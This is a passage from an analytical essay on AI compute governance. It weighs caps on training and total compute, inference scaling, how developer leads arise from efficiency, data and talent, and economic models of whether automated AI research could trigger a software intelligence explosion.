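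One difficulty is that the same amount of compute has different effects at different stages. Epoch AI gives the example of o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of doctoral-level science questions and 50% on hard competition mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Some of the improvement comes from longer reasoning when answering. If OpenAI had spent the extra compute on pre-training instead, the gain at a slope of 6.5 would have been at most 0.6 ECI points.

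Regulators' totals also usually leave out some of the compute that shapes a finished model, including the compute behind a teacher model and behind the reward models that score the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate training text with other models, but President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, did not. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

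After release, a model's abilities depend on its tools and on how much compute its users will pay for. Claude Code, which gives Claude access to external tools and databases, makes the same model much better at programming without further training. Epoch AI still thinks training compute can be used to identify the models that deserve scrutiny. It suggests combining this measure with tests of what models can do, or regulating organisations so that the definition of a training run matters less.

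### Spending more on open mathematics problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides recent evidence on spending per problem. It tests models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved as of August 2026. Bloom chose them because a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

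Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A mistake in the set-up gave Astra nearly twice its intended budget, which makes the run a small experiment on budgets. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the researchers metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's unsuccessful attempts actually ran to about $550. In the same run, it disproved another conjecture at a cost of $405, but the researchers excluded this result from the score. The larger budget therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three, although Astra paced its work by a meter that overstated how much money it had left.

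The researchers then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts it solved five.

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

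Repeated attempts helped with conjectures 548 and 571, since a single attempt at either would probably have failed. But 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures solved none of them. The fixed-budget run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The larger total includes the cost of solving conjectures 74 and 126 again.

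AI mathematics looks much cheaper when reports leave out failed attempts. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* discusses a cost figure of $2,000 for them and notes that it excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing the model.

These attempts don't give a curve of score against cost, because budgets and settings varied and the researchers gave only Astra more money. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) leaves systematic measurement to future work, and the curves that Ord used come from models of 2024 and 2025. The fixed-budget run does show that $300 bought results from Astra but none from only slightly older models. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through OpenAI's release of over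 700 proofs that month. The list doesn't give the cost of those solutions, so they can't show whether a better model or more spending made the difference.

### What inference scaling means for a cap

Ord considers what would happen if developers put most of their additional compute into answering questions. If a model reaches a new level of ability only by using 100 times as much inference, its developer can run a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, which also limits how many AI researchers it could run at once. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers. Stealing a model would be less useful, since the thief would still have to pay to run it at scale. Developers could spread the work over many smaller data centres, making it harder for governments to monitor.

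Thresholds for training compute would also catch fewer of the models that matter. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. The middle rate in the table above would require about 32,000 times as much. He expects such large multiples to be used at first only for a few important tasks. He doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds, because models above the threshold can use more inference too, and the most capable systems will probably still be the ones that took the most compute.

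Developers could instead use the extra inference during training. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. It played thousands of games with search, then trained its network to choose the same moves without searching. Each round made the next round's search stronger, and over 40 days it played 29 million games. Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models, though he knew of no lab that had managed it. A lab that did could greatly improve its best model without releasing anything, and outsiders might not know.

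A cap on the size of training runs would not cover inference after release, and would cover inference during training only if the rules defined it as training. A limit on a developer's total compute covers both, as well as experiments, so no one has to classify each use. Total compute may also predict capability better because it includes all of these uses. For example, Grok 4 probably took far more training compute than GPT-5, but OpenAI had more total compute and the better model. This is only one pair of models, however, and total compute also includes compute used to serve customers, which adds nothing to the next model.

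Total compute is also easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing compute thresholds rely on figures developers report themselves. Cloud companies already record the chips and hours each customer uses, and regulators could use those billing records now. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Counters built into chips would be more reliable, but would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Billing records would reveal more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Google or Meta, which own their chips. Regulators would also have to combine records for customers that use several cloud companies.

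Even a well-measured cap on a developer's total compute would barely limit how much it could use on a few problems. A $1 million attempt at one problem would cost less than a thousandth of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for chips each month. A capped developer could therefore still give a few important tasks, such as breaking into a particular computer system, as much inference as its model can use.

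## How far one developer could pull ahead with equal compute

If a cap gave the leading developers equal compute, they could still differ in methods, training data and staff. An advantage in any of these acts like extra compute, so the scaling formula can convert it into a lead measured in months.

### A hypothetical cap

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to cap each developer's share of compute, so equal compute is hypothetical. The nearest proposals limit something other than shares. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) models a market in allowances for the operations that companies use. Companies in the model use fewer operations than they would without the scheme, but a rich developer could keep the largest share by buying other companies' allowances.

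The essay Keep the Future Human gives an example of an absolute compute limit of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Developers that trained at this limit would have equal training compute. But discarded trial models don't count towards the limit, so a developer with more chips could still run more experiments.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring each company to spend at least a set share of its compute on certain uses, perhaps 70% on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. That would leave 5% for improving its models. OpenAI would have had about 87,000 H100-equivalents for this at the end of 2025, about a tenth of what it used for research. But a company with twice its rival's chips would still have twice as much compute for improving its models.

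The law article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* lists other tools under American antitrust law: limits on deals with suppliers, closer scrutiny of mergers and, as a last resort, a nationalised compute supply. A government that owned the supply could allocate it equally.

The five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Equal shares would have given each 1.2 million. OpenAI would have lost about 30% of its compute, SpaceXAI's would have doubled, and Anthropic's would hardly have changed. At a slope of 6.5 ECI points, OpenAI's expected 6.8-point lead over SpaceXAI would have disappeared.

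A cap sets only a maximum, so compute would be equal only if every developer could afford its full allowance. Even then, research compute could be unequal without anyone breaking the cap. A developer with a rich parent company or a government behind it might put 90% of its chips into research, while a rival that relied on revenue from customers put in 45%. That twofold difference is worth up to 4.5 points.

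### Turning an efficiency advantage into months

Suppose two developers have the same compute, and the leader's methods are m times as efficient as the follower's. The leader then has m times the follower's effective compute. If the follower's effective compute multiplies by G each year, it reaches the leader's present level after t years, where

G^t = m, so t = ln(m) / ln(G)

The denominator, ln(G), is the growth rate of effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, G is 15 and ln(G) is 2.7. An advantage of m = 3 then gives a lead of 1.1 / 2.7 = 0.41 years, or about 5 months. If the cap also freezes compute, G falls to 3 and the same advantage gives a lead of 12 months.

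A developer with three times the effective compute leads by 7.1 ECI points at a slope of 6.5, whether or not the follower's compute is growing. The follower takes longer to gain those points if its compute has stopped growing. In this example, it gains 17.6 points a year with growing compute and 7.1 without. The best ECI score has actually risen by about 14 points a year, and at that rate the lead would be six months instead of the five months in the growing-compute example.

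The table gives the lead for several values of m. Two columns use tenfold yearly growth in efficiency, Epoch AI's best guess when post-training is included.

| Efficiency advantage (m) | Gap in points, slope of 6.5 | Compute grows 5 times, efficiency 3 times | Compute frozen, efficiency grows 3 times | Compute grows 5 times, efficiency 10 times | Compute frozen, efficiency grows 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
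| 2 | 4.5 | 3 months | 8 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 7.1 | 5 months | 12 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 15.0 | 10 months | 25 months | 7 months | 12 months |

These figures are time lags. The leader keeps improving while the follower catches up to the leader's old position, so the follower stays five or twelve months behind until it finds or copies equally good methods.

The growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain, and the uncertainty matters much more if compute is frozen. The best-known estimate is threefold a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Across that range, an advantage of m = 3 gives a lead of 2 to 7 months if compute grows fivefold a year, and 3 months to more than two and a half years if compute is frozen.

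Freezing compute might also slow efficiency growth, because scale-dependent methods would stop bringing larger savings once training runs stopped growing. If efficiency then only doubled each year, an advantage of m = 3 would equal 19 months of progress. Barnett's finding that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically suggests the slowdown would be smaller than this.

A secret method that works better at larger scale would complicate the calculation, because m would grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles each time compute grows fivefold. If one developer had kept the Transformer to itself while every developer's compute grew fivefold a year, its advantage would have nearly doubled each year without any further invention. Freezing compute would have stopped its advantage from growing,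 but it would also have slowed the rivals' progress.

### How large the advantage could be

Even developers with equally good methods would not produce equally good models, because some training runs go better than others. Suppose the efficiency of five developers' best models varies along a bell curve, with a sixfold difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles. On average, the best of the five would be about 1.6 times as efficient as the second-best. That is a lead of two months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or five months if compute is frozen and efficiency grows threefold a year.

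This kind of advantage doesn't last, because luck varies from one round of models to the next. Mertens and colleagues' breakdown of the variation in scores is a better guide here than the 61-fold and 41-fold efficiency spreads they measured, which small models inflate. Differences specific to individual models explained 32 to 47% of the variation, depending on the sample, while lasting differences between developers explained 14 to 34%. With equal compute, the ranking would probably depend more on how each model turned out than on which developers had generally better methods.

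A single invention can be worth much more than this. A rough 2023 calculation by Davidson and colleagues, listed by Epoch AI, found that individual post-training methods usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A developer that kept a 30-fold method secret would lead by 15 months if compute kept growing and by about three years if it were frozen. But these methods often help with particular tasks and add little elsewhere, so the lead would not be in general capability.

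### What o1 gained

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is the best recent example of a breakthrough that owed little to extra training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models. Dividing that estimate by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's probable base model, gives the compute-equivalent gain.

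The gain was about 9 times on the GPQA science questions and around 10 times on two mathematics benchmarks, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar central estimate, with results ranging from 1 to 100 times.

Part of this gain required more compute to run the model. The three versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reason at length gained more than the version that doesn't, and Epoch AI concludes that training and longer answers contributed about equally. A tenfold gain would then be roughly a threefold gain from each, multiplied together. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and under an equal cap a developer would have to take the compute for them from its own allowance. The advantage from training alone would be close to the m = 3 of the worked example.

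The gain from reasoning also varied widely between tasks and was largest in mathematics and programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its longest reasoning, gained four times as much on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA. Reasoning gave essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had pairs of models, and very little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. The uneven gain might alarm someone worried about a decisive lead more than an even one would, because programming skill also helps with breaking into computer systems.

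Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few data points and had to guess which models were built on which others. Its method also doesn't account for improvements in pre-training over the same period, so it may understate the gain from reasoning.

### How soon rivals matched it

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February. R1 trailed the full o1 by about 3 ECI points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 1. Rivals therefore came close to o1 within four to five months of the preview and less than three months after the full release. DeepSeek did so with perhaps a tenth of the training compute that OpenAI used for o1.

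A tenfold advantage should have given OpenAI a ten-month lead if effective compute was growing 15-fold a year. The lead lasted about half as long because rivals learned to do the same thing. DeepSeek had a working version before January 2025. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, was trained partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1 built on V2.5.

Anthropic may have been faster still. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and finds this plausible. It adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models was therefore probably longer than the gap between release dates, but outsiders don't know by how much.

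This breakthrough was easy to copy. OpenAI announced what the model did, so rivals knew the approach worked. Developers could also add reasoning training to a model they already had, without repeating its pre-training. A new design for pre-training would take longer to copy, because each follower would need a new large run to benefit from it. RoseTTAFold, the academic imitation of AlphaFold 2, took seven months and didn't match the original.

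Equal compute would probably make copying faster, because the laboratories with the fewest chips could run both the large tests that show whether a method works at scale and the training run that follows. DeepSeek copied without equal compute, though, so chips may not have determined its speed.

### Secrecy and published methods

At present, a developer that publishes a method still has more chips than most of its rivals. Under an equal cap, its methods would be most of what set it apart, so it would have more reason to keep them secret. Epoch AI refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that firms have less reason to pay for research when rivals can use the results for free. A cap could make developers publish less even if it didn't slow their research.

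Some developers have already become less open for commercial reasons. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu went the other way and released an open model after DeepSeek-R1 came out. Rivals learn less from a closed model, although they can still distil it if they can buy access.

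Keeping a model closed does not stop researchers from talking or changing jobs. Economists distinguish spillovers between firms with similar technology from spillovers between firms in the same area. Epoch AI notes that spillovers within an area probably help the well-resourced laboratories around San Francisco more than developers elsewhere. Under an equal compute cap, OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore struggle to keep secrets from each other but still keep them from a competitor in another country.

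Rules could reduce the advantage that comes from secrecy. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, companies would publish the code and results of their required safety research. A company that used compute reserved for that research to improve its models would use its own resources for gains that every competitor would share. One drawback noted in the proposal is that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it. Companies could keep what they do with the remaining 5% of compute secret, and would do their most valuable work there.

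Full disclosure would go further, but in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member argues that it would in effect force companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and cost the United States much of its lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Auditors could tell a government that one developer had found something important, but rivals would still not have the method.

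Barnett proposes restricting research that raises general AI capabilities, which would limit m. Governments could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He expects enforcement and international verification to be difficult, partly because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

### Hiring researchers

Meta tested how much a developer that already has chips can gain by spending on talent and data. In 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed, it took a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. It also offered researchers at rival laboratories very large sums to join. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the results of this hiring spree were still to be seen.

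Meta released Muse Spark the same month. It trailed the record by 6 ECI points, while Llama 4 Maverick had trailed by almost 10 a year earlier. By August 2026, Meta had still not taken the lead.

The change of about 4 points at release corresponds to 1.9 to 3 times as much effective compute, depending on the slope. This increase includes the effect of Meta's extra chips, so the new staff may account for only part of it.

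Hiring can spread know-how without taking it away from the original laboratory, and OpenAI kept setting records after Meta's hiring campaign. Recruitment therefore seems better at helping a follower catch up than at creating a leader. To lead, a developer needs people who will discover something new, and Meta's experience gives no sign that money can bring them in quickly.

Over longer periods, pay may matter more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much in real terms as those at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI guesses that this is partly why most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

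A cap on compute could intensify competition for staff. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a cap cut this by a tenth, the $5 billion saved would pay 14,000 junior researchers $350,000 each for a year. Far fewer people than that can advance the frontier (Barnett describes the group as relatively small), so much of the money would go into higher pay for the same people. The richest developer could then employ more of the best researchers while using no more compute than its rivals. However, each researcher would have a smaller share of the developer's chips for experiments, which would limit the benefit.

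### Data

Better training data may account for more of the measured progress in efficiency than better algorithms do. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms could explain such a difference, because the two models have similar designs.

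The blogger Beren Millidge argues that better data could give a developer a lead. Early models trained on raw text from the web. Developers now filter and rewrite their text, generate more of it with other models, and aim it at tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring.

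Training on data from a stronger model can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation better explains how developers copy existing models with little compute than how they build new frontier models.

Other evidence is mixed. In Patel and Han's experiments, better text produced a larger saving than better model designs. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text still find very fast progress, which suggests that data from other models doesn't fully explain it. An Epoch AI researcher and his co-authors once estimated that most progress came from needing less data, but small changes to their method could reverse the result.

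Whether data can give one developer a lasting advantage depends on where the data comes from. Every large developer can collect public text. A vendor can sell similar practice tasks to several developers, unless one of them signs an exclusive contract or buys the vendor. Rivals with enough money can also build their own tasks. A cap on compute would not equalise developers' budgets, and a developer could put the money it saved on chips into data.

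Data from customers is harder to reproduce. A company with a billion users sees requests that a smaller rival never sees, and it can learn which answers people accept. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies agree not to train on customer data or on logs from serving customers. The rule is meant to stop companies from using the customer serving required of them to improve their models, but it would also remove an advantage of having the most users.

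A developer can also generate data with a model it hasn't released. Rivals cannot distil from that model, and employees who leave cannot memorize billions of tokens. Rivals could still find out how the developer generated the data and do the same with their own models, but if those models were weaker, the data would probably be worse. The developer's advantage could therefore carry over from one generation of models to the next.

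### Leads that rivals cannot copy

Equal compute would remove the most durable known advantage. A rival can learn a method in months, but it can't copy a data centre, and chips stay useful when methods change or become widely known. A developer with 2.8 times its rival's compute, as OpenAI had over SpaceXAI, keeps that advantage until the rival buys more chips. An efficiency advantage of the same size could be lost through leaks, departing staff or independent discovery.

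If the cap let compute grow, even a fairly large secret would give the leader an advantage of less than a year. Rivals could match the leader's old capability by adding chips and making ordinary improvements, without knowing what the leader had found. If compute were frozen, they would have to improve their methods, so a secret would protect the leader for longer. A cap on share would therefore lead to shorter leads than a freeze on everyone's compute, which would help a government worried about a single dominant developer, though a freeze would slow the arrival of dangerous abilities.

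The speed with which rivals copied o1 may not show how quickly they would catch up with a developer that wanted power over them. OpenAI had a product to sell, so it announced that reasoning models worked and let people use one. A developer that kept a similar discovery secret would give rivals no announcement to react to and no outputs to learn from. If efficiency grew threefold a year, a tenfold advantage would put that developer 25 months ahead under frozen compute, unless a rival found the method independently or an employee took it elsewhere. Under a cap that let compute grow fivefold a year, it would be about ten months ahead.

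## Whether automated AI research would make a lead last

A developer's lead in methods lasts only until rivals find or copy those methods, which would usually take less than a year if compute kept growing. The lead could last longer if AI systems did the research, because the developer with the best models would then also have the best research systems, which could improve its models further.

### How the software feedback loop works

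AI companies already use models to write code, summarise papers and generate training data. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI research, from choosing a question to testing the answer. A developer with such a system could repeat these steps:

1. It runs many copies of its best model as researchers.
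2. The copies find methods that need less compute.
3. With those methods, the same chips can run more copies or train a better model.
4. The larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement.

None of these steps needs new chips. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating this way while hardware stays fixed.

They estimated that the compute needed to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second, and expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might still be slow. If a model needed thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

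### When progress speeds up on fixed hardware

Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but further gains get harder to find. Eth and Davidson give the example of one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The table compares two cases, in which each further doubling takes either 3 times or 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

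| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers triples, a doubled workforce can't keep up and progress slows. If it rises by half, the workforce more than keeps up, and the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months. Physical limits would prevent that, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the first fully automated researchers to be close to those limits.

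The balance depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative effort)^r

On fixed hardware, efficiency determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, and therefore how much effort they add each month. The growth rate of cumulative effort is proportional to

(cumulative effort)^r / cumulative effort = (cumulative effort)^(r − 1)

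This rate of progress rises as effort accumulates if r is greater than 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is less than 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating case.

Slowing progress can still be fast. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, efficiency improves about 30-fold in ten months.

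Suppose two developers follow the accelerating path in the table, and one starts two months before the other. When the follower starts, the leader's methods are twice as efficient as the follower's. About five months later, they are roughly 20 times as efficient, counting partly finished doublings. At a slope of 6.5 ECI points, the leader's advantage grows from 4.5 points to about 19. On the slowing path, the leader's efficiency advantage shrinks from twofold to about 1.2-fold after 16 months. The follower stays two months behind on both paths, so the gap in capability can grow rapidly even when the lead in months stays the same.

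### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. For image recognition, they cite an estimate of 1.4. After allowing for post-training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, they put r between 1 and 4. Because hardware also grew in those years, letting researchers run more and larger experiments, they lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware.

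*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a newer estimate of r. It measures efficiency as how much research a unit of inference compute can do on tasks that AI already performs. In the baseline, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 as logarithmic rates. The ratio of the logarithmic rates gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The table compares this with estimates that Tadepalli collected from other studies.

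| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |
| Tadepalli's baseline | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter |

If r is only slightly above 1, rivals and governments have time to react. If the first doubling takes a month, progress takes almost two years to run away when r is 1.07, but less than three months when r is 3.

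The 0.92 figure pools four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. The highest comes from the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on hard science questions, and it would put r at about 1.4. The lowest counts only methods that save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and it would put r at about 0.1. The lowest estimate deserves more weight than it gets in the pool, because methods whose savings depend on scale would bring few new savings on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues counter that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because their runs were growing, and that with fixed compute they would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

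Tadepalli also argues that r above 1 is not enough. In Tadepalli's model, research requires many different tasks, and people do those that AI can't. If AI takes over new tasks too slowly, the remaining human work limits the pace of research, however much automated work gets done. Standard models instead treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

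He uses METR's time horizons to measure how quickly AI takes over tasks. He assumes that the amount of research work falls off regularly as tasks get longer, so that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. His measure of these capability returns also has to exceed 1, and he estimates it at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model leaves out experiment compute, fully automated research, and AI with better research judgement than any human.

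### Whether experiments would hold research back

Researchers need compute to test ideas. If the number of automated researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, most researchers might be waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a developer can replace compute with research labour. It is the percentage by which a developer raises its compute per researcher when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise. The table shows this for the usual formula with equal weights on compute K and labour L:

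research effort = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

| σ | 4 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 times the effort | 30 times | 266 times |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below 1, software progress alone can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

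They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In their baseline calculation, they attribute this increase to the lower relative price and get σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

The other calculation assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. It therefore counts how many such experiments a developer can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest runs. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

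The estimates differ because they rest on different explanations of the same purchases. Each unit of compute became cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Developers may have bought more compute because it became cheaper or because each experiment needed more of it.

We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The higher estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1,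 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

The main dispute is over how large useful experiments have to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better methods let experiments use less compute. If anyone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that better methods improve the frontier model as well, so a developer with a fixed number of chips can still run only the same number of frontier-sized tests. Eth and Davidson's argument therefore depends on small tests remaining informative as the best models improve.

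Training time is a separate obstacle, because a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. They expect training time to delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

### How far AI had automated research in 2026

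Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI was already speeding up its own development enough to sustain the acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(efficiency)

They assume that the returns to research are 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, and use 6.5 for the last number. With these values, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

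Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and that research effort rises by less than individual productivity because it also depends on inputs other than labour. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it was getting stronger.

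The conclusion holds under two other sets of assumptions, because the threshold stays above 9% in both. If efficiency only doubled each year, as the recent rise in ECI scores implies at a slope of 6.5, the threshold would be about 25%. If the slope were 3.5 and efficiency grew twelvefold, it would be about 13%. But a loop that is too weak on average over two years could become strong enough later, as models take on harder parts of research.

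Companies publish other measures, all self-reported. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its staff 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

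Anthropic has also tried to measure its automation directly. According to Tadepalli, it divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and it published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

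The added productivity hasn't clearly sped up AI progress so far. The record ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, close to the rate Epoch AI found before coding agents became common. However, a two-year trend could miss a recent acceleration. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%.

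Automation may also speed up some kinds of progress much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where a computer can check the result, such as making software run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Some of these gains are limited, since software that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can only become twice as fast. They warn that this could produce a "growth spurt" that stops once the remaining obstacles are things AI can't improve. Even a short spurt in a checkable skill such as hacking could matter to rivals, whatever happened to general capability.

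### Which caps limit automated researchers

Automated researchers run on inference compute, so a cap on a developer's total compute limits how many it can run, unlike a cap on the size of training runs. A cap on total compute also covers experiments, so it limits research whether the bottleneck is researchers or experiments.

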